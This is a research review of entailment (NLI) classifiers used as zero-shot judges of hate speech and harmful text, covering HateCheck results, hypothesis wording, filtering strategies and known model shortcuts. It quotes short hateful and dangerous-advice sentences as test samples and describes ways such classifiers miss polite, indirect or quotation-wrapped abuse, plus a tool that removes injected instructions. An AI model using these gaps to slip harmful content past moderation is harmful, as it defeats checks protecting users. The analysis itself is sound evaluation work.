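# Can entailment classifiers recognise harm that is politely, sarcastically or indirectly phrased?

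## How an entailment model is used to judge harmful text

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text implies another. An NLI model takes a premise, which is treated as true, and a hypothesis to test against it. The model labels the pair entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the two conflict, and neutral if the premise doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true. For example, if the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field," the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral because it may or may not be true, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction.

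The entailment task is not specific to harm, but the hypothesis can be any sentence, including "That contains hate speech", so an NLI model can be used as a moderator. The operator supplies a post or a chatbot's reply as the premise and flags it if the model returns entailment. An NLI model used this way is an entailment judge. Whether it still works when harm is phrased politely, sarcastically or indirectly depends a good deal on what the model learned to treat as "following from" a text.

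### What the training data taught

The dog example comes from the instructions given to the crowd workers who wrote the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), the dataset presented in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). SNLI holds 570,152 sentence pairs, and nearly all the premises are photo captions. About 2,500 workers saw captions without the photos and wrote three new captions for each, one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. These became the labels entailment, neutral and contradiction. For about a tenth of the pairs, four other workers independently chose a label. Counting the original label, at least three of the five labels matched in 98% of these pairs, and all five matched in 58%. Agreement was weakest on neutral, with a chance-corrected score of 0.60, compared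 with 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction.

Photo captions are short and literal. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) used the same method on more varied text in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. Their corpus, usually called MNLI, has 433,000 pairs whose premises come from ten kinds of American English, including telephone calls, government reports, travel guides and fiction. For each premise, workers again wrote one sentence that was definitely correct about the situation, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect.

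Both sets of instructions let workers use "what you know about the world", so the labels didn't depend on logic alone. The standard for entailment was still strict. For example, one MNLI premise is "I am a lacto-vegetarian", and its hypothesis is "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy." Many readers would guess that the hypothesis is true, but the majority label is neutral.

A model trained on such pairs takes the premise and hypothesis as one input sequence. Its final layer produces a score for each label, and a standard formula converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one.

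### Turning a category into a sentence

Yin, Hay and Roth (2019), in *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification*, made a general classifier out of this. They wanted to sort texts into categories for which the model had received no labelled examples, a setting called zero-shot classification. An ordinary classifier stores its categories as numbers, so the meaning of a word like "sports" plays no part in the result. The entailment method puts the meaning back:

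1. The text to classify becomes the premise.
2. The category becomes a sentence. Yin and colleagues used templates such as "this text is about ?" for topics and "this text expresses ?" for emotions, and filled the gap with the category's name or its dictionary definition.
3. The NLI model labels the pair, and entailment counts as membership of the category.

They also merged neutral with contradiction, which leaves a choice between entailment and non-entailment. For a judge of harm that merger has a consequence: a text whose harmfulness the model scores as undecided gets a pass. (Some later judges discard the neutral score instead, which changes the outcome.)

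The early results were promising but uneven. A model trained on MNLI alone picked the right topic out of ten 37.9% of the time, compared with 10% for always guessing the same topic. On emotions it scored 22.3, compared with 5.9 for always naming the most common emotion. Results were good for concrete categories such as "water" and "shelter" but poor for "evacuation" and "regime change", which Yin and colleagues attributed to the abstractness of those two categories. They also give an example from the emotion data, "when my brother was very late in arriving home from work", where the right answer is fear although no word in the sentence means fear. A reader infers it from knowing what lateness can signify, and recognising hidden harm often requires the same kind of inference.

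### Where entailment judges are in use

An entailment model can be used to moderate text without being trained on examples of harmful text. In *Hypothesis Engineering for Zero-Shot Hate Speech Detection*, Goldzycher and Schneider (2022) gave the hypothesis "That contains hate speech" to bart-large-mnli, a version of the BART language model fine-tuned on MNLI. They tested it on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short cases written by Paul Röttger and colleagues to probe hate-speech detectors. With no hate-speech training examples, the model labelled 79.4% of the cases correctly, slightly more than the 76.6% of Perspective, Google Jigsaw's toxicity detector at the time. Goldzycher, Preisig and colleagues (2023) applied the approach to Arabic, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Natural Language Inference for Hate Speech Detection*. *Arabic Hate Speech Identification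 and Masking in Social Media* (2025) includes multilingual NLI models among the classifiers it tests.

Factuality checking fits the original task more closely, since the evidence can be the premise and the claim the hypothesis. Entailment models also filter text before it reaches other systems. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (Datta, Umble and colleagues, 2026) describes SONAR, which uses the scores of an off-the-shelf NLI model to find and delete instructions that an attacker has hidden in retrieved text.

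The 2020 entailment model bart-large-mnli is still a common baseline. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026), for instance, uses it to sort Reddit replies to misinformation. A popular successor is deberta-v3-large-zeroshot-v2.0, from Moritz Laurer and colleagues. It labels stances in *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel--Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026) and medical abstracts in *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026). There is also a version built on the newer ModernBERT encoder, mentioned in *It's All in The [MASK]* (2025).

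*BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026) compared 38 models on 22 zero-shot tasks, several of which concern abuse, and scored them by macro-F1. For each category, F1 combines the share of assigned labels that are right with the share of true cases found. Macro-F1 is the average of these scores across categories, and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Type | Insults | Threats | Obscenity | Offensive posts | All 22 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
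| bart-large-mnli | NLI | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, trained on five NLI sets | NLI | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B | search reranker | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct (12B) | chat model | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.67 |

DeBERTa is the best NLI model in the comparison, but it scores below the 8- and 12-billion-parameter models on every kind of abuse in the table. Much of its appeal is its smaller size, at about 300 million parameters. On the benchmark's one factuality task, spotting summaries that misreport a news article, the NLI models scored between 0.33 and 0.51, which is no better than guessing. But the benchmark presents each example as a single text to label, so this is not a fair test of the usual setup, in which the model receives the evidence and the claim separately.

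### Five ways for form and content to part

"Politely phrased harm" covers several different things, and a judge could handle one of them well and another badly.

- Courteous wording throughout. "With the greatest respect to our older colleagues, might they not be happier leaving the technical work to others?" The prejudice and the politeness occupy the same words.
- Courteous text added around harmful text. "I'm sorry if this comes across badly. Your cousin is an idiot. Have a lovely weekend!" Here the insult survives intact, and a judge that checked one sentence at a time would still meet it in plain form.
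- Sarcasm. "Oh good, another woman driver. I feel safer already." The literal meaning is approving and the intended one is the reverse.
- Indirection. "Since that family moved in, I've started locking up my bicycle." The writer accuses nobody of theft and leaves the reader to do it.
- Calm advice that is dangerous. "Chest pain that comes and goes is nothing to worry about. A warm bath usually settles it." There is no hostility to conceal. The tone is neutral because the writer may well believe it.

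Sarcastic or indirect harm is difficult to recognise because it is hard to work out what the writer means. The meaning of the chest-pain advice is clear, but recognising the harm requires knowing that the advice is false and could kill someone.

### Why harm is an awkward hypothesis

Getting from the chest-pain advice to the statement "This text is harmful" requires two premises besides the recommendation itself. The first is the world knowledge that intermittent chest pain can signal a heart attack and that delay is dangerous. The second is a norm, such as "advice that leads people to put off urgent care counts as harmful."

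SNLI and MNLI workers judged what was correct about the situation a sentence described. They could use world knowledge, so that is not the main obstacle in principle, but their instructions never asked them to apply a norm. "That contains hate speech" is a claim about the sentence itself, and about whether it breaks a rule that the sentence doesn't state. MNLI also required an entailed statement to be definitely true. The remark about the bicycle works because its accusation is not definite, so a model that had learned the MNLI standard faithfully would have good reason to return neutral.

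Definitions of hate speech also vary between datasets. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) gives the definitions used by four of them. One dataset, Dynamic, excludes attacks on people solely for being male, white or heterosexual. HateCheck's definition lists sex among the protected characteristics and makes no such exception. An insult to men as men could therefore be hate speech under one definition and not the other, so a model cannot determine the correct label from the text alone. Giving the model the dataset's definition did not reliably help, even with models designed to accept instructions. Across 28 comparisons, Paschalides and colleagues found that adding the definition significantly improved agreement with the dataset's labels in eight and significantly worsened it in eight.

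The method may still work, because a model can associate "hate speech" with the right texts without deriving anything from a norm. The 79.4% score on HateCheck suggests that bart-large-mnli does something like this. But if the association depends largely on hostile words, it will fail when harmful text is phrased politely.

### Missed harm and false alarms

An entailment judge can make two kinds of error: it can pass a harmful text (missed harm, or a false negative) or flag a harmless one (a false alarm, or a false positive). Polite wording mainly risks causing missed harm, but a sensible measure of missed harm also requires counting false alarms.

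Of the 3,728 cases in HateCheck, 2,563 are hateful, so a judge that flagged everything would be right 68.8% of the time and miss no harm. An accuracy of 79.4% is therefore less impressive than it first looks. Many of the errors Goldzycher and Schneider found were false alarms. Their basic judge flagged every case in which the writer quoted or mentioned hate to condemn it.

A more extreme example comes from Paschalides and colleagues, who used the same BART model as a baseline in October 2026. Its macro-F1 was 0.355 on Dynamic, 0.196 on MHS and 0.237 on HateXplain (both sets of social media comments), and 0.407 on HateCheck, where OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol reached 0.976. Given the number of hateful and harmless texts in each set, a model that flagged everything would score 0.355, 0.196, 0.236 and 0.407. The scores match so closely that the BART model was evidently calling almost every text hateful.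 The hypotheses in this experiment contained a full definition of hate speech, and Yin and colleagues had already found that definitions alone make poor hypotheses, so the failure may be due more to the set-up than to the model. A model that flags almost everything would catch polite insults, but it would flag harmless texts too.

### The test that is missing

A direct test would compare a hostile and a courteous version of each harmful output, written with the same content. Researchers would run both versions through an entailment classifier and count how often the verdict changes with the tone. They would also need to include harmless texts in both tones, to detect a classifier that flags everything. No published study appears to have run this test on an entailment classifier.

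The available evidence is indirect. Some researchers have made small adversarial edits to the inputs of NLI models to find out which surface features drive the labels. Others have tested these models on implied meaning, irony, prejudice or medical misinformation. A separate group of studies examines LLM judges, which are large language models prompted or fine-tuned to label outputs safe or unsafe. In *Style Over Substance*, for example, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added fixed sentences before or after unchanged replies and counted how often the judges changed their verdicts. These experiments isolate tone, which the NLI tests seldom do. But LLM judges are usually many times larger than entailment classifiers and are trained quite differently, so a weakness in one is little more than a reason to look for it in the other.

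## How the wording of the hypothesis changes the verdict

The operator of an entailment judge has to choose a sentence to use as the hypothesis and a rule for turning the model's scores into a yes or no. Either choice can change the verdict on the same text.

### From three scores to a verdict

The usual rule for a harm judge starts from the model's three scores:

1. Drop the neutral score.
2. Convert the other two scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum.
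3. Flag the text if the probability of entailment is 0.5 or more.

The model card of Facebook's *bart-large-mnli* includes sample code that discards the neutral class in this way, and Goldzycher and Schneider followed it in their hate-speech experiments.

Suppose a model scores a post at 0.5 for contradiction, 3.0 for neutral and 1.0 for entailment. Raising e to those powers gives 1.65, 20.09 and 2.72. With neutral dropped, the probability of entailment is

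$$\frac{2.72}{2.72 + 1.65} = 0.62$$

and the judge flags the post. With all three scores kept, it is

$$\frac{2.72}{2.72 + 1.65 + 20.09} = 0.11$$

and neutral gets 0.82. The judge has flagged a post for which neutral was by far the most probable label. A neutral score of 30 would have led to the same 0.62, because the rule simply flags any text whose entailment score is at least as high as its contradiction score. An operator who sees 0.62 may take it for moderate confidence that the post is hateful, when the model mostly found the question undecided.

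Other rules, such as that of Yin and colleagues, count neutral as non-entailment. For models trained on all three labels, Aarab gives a formula that subtracts the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the neutral and contradiction scores from the entailment score. For the post above, the result is 1.0 − ln(20.09 + 1.65), or about −2.08. A negative result means that entailment is less likely than the other two labels combined, so this rule does not flag the post.

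The difference matters most for indirect harm. If the model labels the remark about locking up the bicycle neutral, a rule that keeps the neutral score will not flag it. The usual rule can still flag it, because a slight lean towards entailment is enough. But the usual rule will also flag harmless texts that the model labels neutral with the same slight lean. Catching an implied insult under this rule is therefore weak evidence that the model recognised it.

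### Twenty-eight wordings of one question

Goldzycher and Schneider looked for the best way to word the claim that a text is hateful. They joined "this", "that" or "it" (with or without "text" or "example") to "is" or "contains", followed by "hate speech", "hateful" or "hateful content". They also added a few fragments such as "Hateful", for a total of 28 hypotheses, and tested each one with bart-large-mnli on all 3,728 HateCheck cases.

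| Hypothesis | Accuracy on HateCheck |
|---|---|
| That contains hate speech. | 79.4% |
| This text contains hate speech. | 78.8% |
| This text is hateful. | 78.7% |
| This is hateful. | 70.6% |
| This text is hate speech. | 69.5% |
| (flagging every case) | 68.8% |
| This example is hate speech. | 67.2% |
| That example is hate speech. | 66.6% |

The hypotheses all mean the same thing to a human moderator, but their wording changed the model's score. Replacing "is" with "contains" in "This text is hate speech" raised it by 9.3 points, and deleting "text" from "This text is hateful" lowered it by 8.1. Three of the 28 hypotheses scored worse than flagging everything. The best scored 79.4%, but this is slightly inflated because Goldzycher and Schneider chose that hypothesis using the same cases they scored it on. The average, 75.1%, is a fairer guess at what an operator would get from a sensible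 sentence chosen without testing.

### Which cases the judge got wrong

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) divided the cases in *HateCheck* into 29 tests, which makes it possible to see where the errors fall. Eighteen tests cover hateful text and 11 cover harmless text that resembles it. The researchers based the tests on earlier research and on interviews with 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. Each harmless case slightly alters a hateful one to provide a contrast, as "I love immigrants" does with "I hate immigrants".

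The table shows how often the classifier was right on some of these tests. The middle column is for the single hypothesis "That contains hate speech", and the last column is for a version that added further hypotheses to correct the errors of the first.

| Type of case | Cases | One hypothesis | All four strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hateful* | | | |
| Phrased as a question | 140 | 99.3% | 94.3% |
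| Phrased as an opinion | 133 | 100% | 97.7% |
| Positive statement negated ("… lives do not matter") | 140 | 100% | 97.1% |
| Implicit derogation ("… belong in a zoo") | 140 | 89.3% | 76.4% |
| Expressed with a slur | 144 | 85.4% | 72.9% |
| *Harmless* | | | |
| Denounces hate and quotes it | 173 | 0% | 100% |
| Denounces hate without quoting it | 141 | 0% | 8.5% |
| Hateful statement negated ("No … deserves to die") | 133 | 33.1% | 38.4% |
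| Abuse of an individual, unrelated to any group | 65 | 7.7% | 78.5% |
| Abuse of unprotected groups, such as professions | 62 | 11.3% | 95.2% |
| Swearing at nobody in particular | 100 | 43.0% | 93.0% |
| Neutral statement that names a group | 126 | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| *All 3,728 cases* | | 79.4% | 87.3% |

With the single hypothesis, the judge caught 96% of the hateful cases but passed only 42% of the harmless ones. Multiplying each test's error rate by its number of cases gives 98 missed harms and 670 false alarms, so 87% of its mistakes were false alarms.

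Most of those false alarms involve hostile language that isn't aimed at a protected group, or that the writer rejects. "You make me sick" is abusive but isn't hate speech by HateCheck's definition, and the judge nearly always flagged such cases. It also flagged every denouncement of hate. It seldom flagged a sentence merely for naming a group, since it was right on 96.0% of neutral statements and 97.4% of positive ones. The judge probably reacts to hostility wherever it appears in the text and whoever it is aimed at. It doesn't rely only on rude words, since it caught all 140 negated positive statements, such as "… lives do not matter", which use ordinary words and contain no slurs.

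Mild grammatical framing did not hide hate either. The judge caught nearly all the hateful questions and all the hateful opinions. But the framing softened them only slightly. One question, "Why is it that all immigrants are repulsive?", names the group and states the insult openly, and "I think that" does little to disguise a call for killing. These results suggest that a judge can recognise hate in a polite frame when the hostile words remain, but they don't show whether it can recognise prejudice expressed without hostile words.

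Implicit derogation is closer to that. The judge missed 15 of these 140 cases, a higher rate than for open insults or threats. It still caught more (89.3%) than Perspective (85.0%) and two versions of the language model BERT that Röttger and colleagues had trained on hate speech (71.4% and 61.4%). Some of that lead may come from flagging more text in general, since the judge passed only 42% of the harmless cases and Perspective passed 48%. Perspective also flagged over 80% of the denouncements, so entailment models aren't the only ones that mistake criticism of hate for hate.

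### Four strategies with several hypotheses

An operator can also put more than one question to the same text. Goldzycher and Schneider used this to design four corrections, which they call strategies, for errors they had found on HateCheck:

- Filtering by target. Seven extra hypotheses, such as "This text is about immigrants", test whether the text concerns a protected group. If the model rejects them all, any flag becomes a pass.
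- Filtering counterspeech. A pattern-matching rule finds words in quotation marks and replaces them with a placeholder. The judge flags the text only if the quoted words are hateful and the surrounding text entails "This text supports X", where X is the placeholder.
- Filtering reclaimed slurs. People sometimes use a slur for their own group without hostility. If the text entails "This text is about myself", a flag becomes a pass.
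- Catching dehumanising comparisons. A pass becomes a flag if the text mentions a protected group, has a negative sentiment and is about insects, apes, primates, rats or a plague.

Together, the filters raised accuracy by 7.9 points, to 87.3%. The counterspeech filter contributed most, adding 4.6 points when used alone, followed by the target filter (3.3). False alarms fell from 670 to roughly 280.

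However, the number of harmful cases missed roughly doubled, from 98 to about 200. Detection fell most for implicit derogation, by 12.9 points to 76.4%. It fell by 12.5 points for hate expressed with a slur, and by a similar amount for hate with deliberate misspellings, such as numbers in place of letters. Goldzycher and Schneider attribute part of this to the target filter, which removes a flag when the model can't tell which group the text is about. A writer who hints at a group without naming it would therefore be more likely to escape detection.

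The reclaimed-slur filter lowered accuracy on implicit derogation even more, by 10 points when used alone. First-person wording is probably responsible. One of HateCheck's examples of implicit derogation begins "I'd rather die than date", and a model could easily classify such a sentence as being about the writer. The filter also lowered accuracy by a few points on threats, questions and opinions, and the published examples of threats and opinions also begin with "I". Prejudice phrased as a personal preference or a private worry is often written in the first person, so a filter that exempts self-description is especially risky for polite text.

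Only the strategy for dehumanising comparisons was meant to reduce missed harm, and it had no effect on implicit derogation, the type of case it was designed for.

The counterspeech filter checks for hate only inside quotation marks, so a writer could evade it by putting abuse around an innocent quotation. HateCheck doesn't expose this weakness. When Goldzycher and Schneider tested the surrounding text as well, the filter's whole gain disappeared because the model mistook angry denunciations of hate for hate. The filter's accuracy also depends on the wording of its hypothesis. On the 173 cases that quote hate, "This text supports X" gave the right answer every time, "That text supports X" did so 85.5% of the time and "That example is for X" never did. Even the perfect score isn't conclusive, because every writer in this test opposes the quotation and a model that always answered "contradiction"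 would also score 100%.

### The same judge on real comments

Having designed the strategies around HateCheck's errors, Goldzycher and Schneider needed a test on other material. They used ETHOS, a set of about 1,000 YouTube and Reddit comments that Mollas, Chrysopoulou and Karlos (2020), in *ETHOS*, selected for balance and had crowd workers check. *A Survey on Automatic Online Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages* (2024) gives the hateful share as 44.39%, so a judge that passed everything would be right about 56% of the time. (The shares that Goldzycher and Schneider print, 64.1% hateful and 25.9% not, don't add up to 100%.)

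The hypothesis "That contains hate speech." scored 69.6% on these comments. Using all four strategies together raised the score to 79.6%, close to the 80.0% and 80.4% of two language models trained on ETHOS. Nearly all the gain came from the target filter, which here tested for characteristics such as religion and disability rather than named groups. The counterspeech filter, which was very successful on HateCheck, had no effect here, and catching dehumanising comparisons lowered the score by 0.1 points.

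The target and reclaimed-slur filters can only turn flags into passes, so they improve the results only when they remove more false alarms than they create misses. Their combined gain of 10.1 points is a net correction of about 100 comments. The single hypothesis got roughly 300 wrong, so at least a third of its errors on real comments were false alarms. The published figures don't show whether the rest were mostly also false alarms or hateful comments that it missed.

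In their later work on five other languages, Goldzycher and colleagues kept the three filters and dropped the fourth strategy. They found the filters useful when they knew what kinds of text to expect but had no suitable English training data. When such data existed, training a model directly on English hate speech was hard to outperform.

### Other models prefer other wordings

Yuzbashyan, Banar and colleagues (2023) found in *An Exploration of Zero-Shot Natural Language Inference-Based Hate Speech Detection* that "contains" is not consistently better than "is", so operators cannot simply adopt it. The researchers tested 111 hypotheses on three models: bart-large-mnli, the multilingual XLM-RoBERTa, and flan-t5-large, a general text model whose training included NLI data. Their four datasets were HateCheck, a set of tweets, a set of Reddit posts, and FRENK, a set of Facebook comments about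 migrants and LGBT people. They used the same rule as before, with neutral dropped.

On the same FRENK comments, flan-t5-large did better with "contains" when the hypothesis used "xenophobic" and with "is" when it used "racist". "This text contains xenophobic content" gave a macro-F1 of 66.8 (out of 100), compared with 55.8 for "This text is xenophobic". Replacing "This text" with "It" in the first hypothesis lowered the score by 13.8 points, to 53.0. For "racist", the model scored 69.1 with "It is racist" and 66.5 with "This text contains racist content".

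With the best of 111 hypotheses chosen for each model and dataset, the models scored between 70.4 and 73.4 on FRENK. This was higher than the 69.7 that an ensemble of classifiers scored after training on the tweets, but lower than the 79.7 it scored after training on FRENK. An operator without labelled examples could not know which hypothesis was best.

Yuzbashyan and colleagues then found that hypotheses that worked well on one dataset tended to work well on others with the same model, but carried over less often to a different model on the same dataset. They advise keeping a successful hypothesis when the data changes and looking for a new one when the model changes.

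A further experiment casts doubt on whether the models use the meaning of the hypothesis at all. Yuzbashyan and colleagues split FRENK into its two topics and tried hypotheses about specific kinds of prejudice. On the comments about migrants, the best hypothesis for flan-t5-large was "This text is misandric", meaning hostile to men, which scored 75.1. "This text is hostile to migrants" scored only 61.6. On the comments about LGBT people, its best hypothesis was "This text is racist". BART's best hypothesis named the matching group on both topics, but on the LGBT comments "This text is hostile to woman" scored within half a point of it. An attack on migrants doesn't imply hostility to men, so a model that does well with such a hypothesis is presumably detecting general hostility. That fits the pattern of false alarms on HateCheck and suggests that the model may miss harm without a hostile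 tone.

Ghilene, Niaouri and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of Socially Unacceptable Discourse with Zero-shot Learning*, varied only the verb in the hypothesis. They used sentences of the form "this text contains hate speech", with one version for each category in a dataset, and chose the category that scored highest. Across 12 datasets and 19 verbs, "contains" was the best verb for the RoBERTa model, with an average F1 of 45.7, and "supports" was the worst, at 22.6. For BART, "supports" was best at 44.4 and "contains" worst at 27.6. Goldzycher and Schneider had found "contains" the better verb for the same BART model. They had asked for a yes or no on one hypothesis, while Ghilene and colleagues compared several, and that difference may be enough to reverse the ranking. "This text questions hate speech" scored 42.0 with BART, well above "contains", although a text that questions hate speech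 would normally oppose it.

The same researchers also hid the words in each text that were most similar to the name of the category. If the models had depended on those words alone, their scores should have fallen sharply. BART's scores fell on all 12 datasets, but never by more than 8.1 points, and RoBERTa's rose slightly on four. So the models also use information from the rest of the text. This is some evidence against the simplest account, which is that such classifiers "rely heavily on lexical patterns" (*LIME*, 2022). But it is limited, because hiding words similar to "offensive" or "hate" may leave many other hostile words in place.

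### Results from 2026

These experiments used models from 2019 to 2022, and better options for moderation are now available. The newer results do little to strengthen the case for the method.

Aarab's March 2026 benchmark shows that more varied NLI training helps. Models trained on five NLI datasets beat older ones such as bart-large-mnli by an average of 6 points of macro-F1. Whether training merged neutral into non-entailment or kept it as a separate label made little difference overall. But a search reranker with 0.6 billion parameters, only about twice the size of the largest DeBERTa model, scored higher than every NLI model in the comparison. Aarab used one fixed wording per category for all 38 models. Because wording matters so much, some of the low scores on individual tasks, such as BART's 0.08 on threats, may be due as much to a poorly suited hypothesis as to the model.

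In the most recent HateCheck results, from Paschalides and colleagues in October 2026, GPT-6 Sol scored a macro-F1 of 0.976. The error counts above imply about 0.71 for Goldzycher and Schneider's single hypothesis. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.974 at about a tenth of GPT-6 Sol's cost. Jev, a commercial model built to choose between set answers, scored 0.960 at about three cents per thousand texts, which weakens the price argument for entailment judges. Laya scored 0.701. It is more like the entailment models, since it uses an encoder of similar size and chooses between answers written in ordinary language.

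The same paper includes a modern test of the idea behind the four strategies. Paschalides and colleagues split the verdict into separate questions, such as whether a text targets people for a protected characteristic and whether it conveys abuse, and flagged the text only if the answers met the dataset's definition. Across ten models and three datasets, this significantly improved the result in 6 of 30 comparisons and made it significantly worse in 11. On HateCheck it helped none of the ten models and harmed three. Five of the six improvements came mainly from fewer false alarms, as they had for Goldzycher and Schneider. The losses could be severe, and one model, Decider, went from catching 76% of HateCheck's hateful cases to 17%. Each extra condition gives the classifier another chance to miss a hateful text, and a text that only hints at its target or its hostility is likely to fail one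 of them.

### What HateCheck cannot show

HateCheck's cases average fewer than nine words. Röttger and colleagues produced about 90% of the original cases from 460 templates, filling in the names of seven groups, so many cases differ by only a word or two. The 140 cases of implicit derogation are probably 20 sentences repeated for each group. If so, the judge's 15 misses could come from as few as three sentences, and the 89.3% is a much less precise estimate than it would be with 140 independent sentences.

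None of the 29 tests covers polite phrasing. Röttger and colleagues also left out humour, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful, and removed cases on which fewer than four of five annotators agreed with the intended label. These choices were reasonable for a diagnostic test, but they exclude much of the material that makes polite or sarcastic harm difficult to recognise. Each case also stands alone, whereas a chatbot's reply may run to several paragraphs and answer a particular question, which can make an otherwise harmless sentence cruel.

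Röttger and colleagues warn that a good score on one of their tests shows only the absence of a particular weakness. The 100% on hate phrased as an opinion means that the judge still recognises hate introduced by "I think that" when the sentence is short, names its target and contains an open insult. HateCheck has also been public since 2020, so recent models may have seen its cases during training. Paschalides and colleagues could not rule this out for the models they tested, so the 0.976 may partly reflect familiarity with the cases.

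## Shortcuts found by adversarial tests of entailment models

NLI models are trained to predict the right label, regardless of how they reach it. If a surface feature of the text predicts the label well enough, a model can rely on that feature instead of comparing what the two texts mean. Researchers call this a shortcut. An entailment judge that reacts mainly to hostile words would be using one, so it helps to know which shortcuts these models are prone to and whether further training removes them.

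### Guessing the label from the hypothesis alone

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on only the hypotheses of SNLI and MNLI. Entailment can't be judged without a premise, so the classifier should have done little better than always choosing the most common label, which is right about 35% of the time. Instead, it labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test pairs and 53.9% of the MNLI pairs correctly.

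The clues came from the habits of the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses. To write a false statement, they often used a negation, so "nobody" and "never" became signs of contradiction. To write a true one, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". To write a neutral one, they added a cause or a purpose. The dog example in the SNLI instructions probably encouraged this, since its entailed and neutral sentences follow the same patterns. "Cat" also became a sign of contradiction, apparently because so many photos show dogs.

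Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar check on ten datasets with a neural network given only the hypotheses. On six of them, it did better than always guessing the most common label. On one, it scored 86.6%, while the best published model that also used the premises scored 80.6%. It did no better than guessing the most common label on the other four datasets, so the problem depends on how people build a dataset. The largest gains were on SNLI and MNLI, where workers had been asked to write hypotheses to fit a given label.

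Models that receive both texts use these clues too. Gururangan and colleagues divided the test pairs into easy ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier labelled correctly, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three NLI models scored 87.6% on the easy MNLI pairs and 64.1% on the hard ones. However, the hypothesis-only classifier scores zero on the hard pairs by definition, so a model that gets 64.1% of them right must be making substantial use of the premise.

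This shortcut matters less for a judge of harm than one would expect from the numbers, because the judge uses the same hypothesis for every text. Any effect that the words "That contains hate speech" have by themselves is the same for polite and hostile texts. The wording can still make the judge stricter or more lenient overall, which may be part of the reason hypotheses with the same meaning gave such different accuracies on HateCheck. It may also help explain why "This text is misandric" worked well on comments about migrants, if that wording happened to make the model about as strict as the dataset's labels.

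### Word overlap

Other shortcuts depend on both the premise and the hypothesis. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MNLI accept a hypothesis if all its words appear in the premise. This rule usually works in MNLI, where 2,158 training pairs support it and 261 contradict it. The researchers tested three versions of the rule, each narrower than the one before.

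| Shortcut | Premise | Hypothesis wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All the words appear in the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| The words appear there in an unbroken sequence | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| The words form a complete grammatical unit there | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

McCoy and colleagues' test set, HANS, has 30,000 pairs generated from templates. The shortcuts give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong one for the rest. They tested four models trained on MNLI. The best of these, BERT, scored 84.1% on MNLI itself. All four models were nearly always right when the shortcut was right. When it was wrong, most of their scores were below 10%, while guessing would give 50%. Crowd workers averaged 76% and did about equally well on both halves, so they were not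 using the shortcuts. Three linguists averaged 97%.

BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", although earlier work had found that it can distinguish subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues conclude that BERT probably had the grammatical information, but that the MNLI examples did not show clearly how to use it for inference. A model might likewise represent the difference between courteous respect and courteous contempt but not use it, because its NLI training seldom required it to.

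Word overlap can't work in quite the same way in a harm judge, because an ordinary insult shares hardly any words with "That contains hate speech". Texts that do share words with it often discuss or condemn hate speech. A judge that relied on overlap would tend to flag those texts and miss the insult. This could have contributed to the false alarms on HateCheck's denouncements of hate, but a general sensitivity to hostile language would also explain them.

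The grammatical shortcut would also cause false alarms. BERT was right on only 49% of the pairs in which the premise puts a statement after a word like "if" and the hypothesis asserts it. A judge with this weakness would treat a hateful statement as the writer's own even when the writer only supposes or rejects it. The weakness wouldn't cause the judge to miss an insult merely because a polite phrase introduces it.

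### Phrases that add no content

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) ran the NLI experiment closest to a test of courteous filler. They added phrases that are always true and so can't change the correct label. One test added "and true is true" five times to the end of the premise, and another added it once to the end of the hypothesis. A third added a similar phrase containing "not" to the hypothesis.

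| Model | MNLI unchanged | Filler in premise | Filler in hypothesis | Filler with "not" in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked recurrent encoder | 74.2% | 48.2% | 47.2% | 39.5% |
| Gated-attention encoder | 73.7% | 63.7% | 58.3% | 52.4% |
| RiverCorners | 71.3% | 48.6% | 53.7% | 49.5% |
| InferSent | 70.3% | 58.7% | 50.0% | 46.8% |
| Basic recurrent network | 70.2% | 49.7% | 57.0% | 51.4% |
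| Bag of words | 63.5% | 48.0% | 53.6% | 43.7% |

The first test is the most useful comparison because it puts the filler in the premise, where a chatbot's apology or compliment would be, and leaves the rest of the text intact. The filler lowered the models' scores by 10 to 26 points, but annotators who labelled a sample of these pairs still agreed with the original label 85% of the time, about as often as on ordinary MNLI pairs.

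Most of the new errors were wrong neutral labels. For the basic recurrent network, the published error rates imply that these rose from about 11% of all pairs to 38%. A judge that counts neutral as a pass would miss harm as a result. The change might not affect a judge that drops the neutral score, but accuracy figures alone aren't enough to tell.

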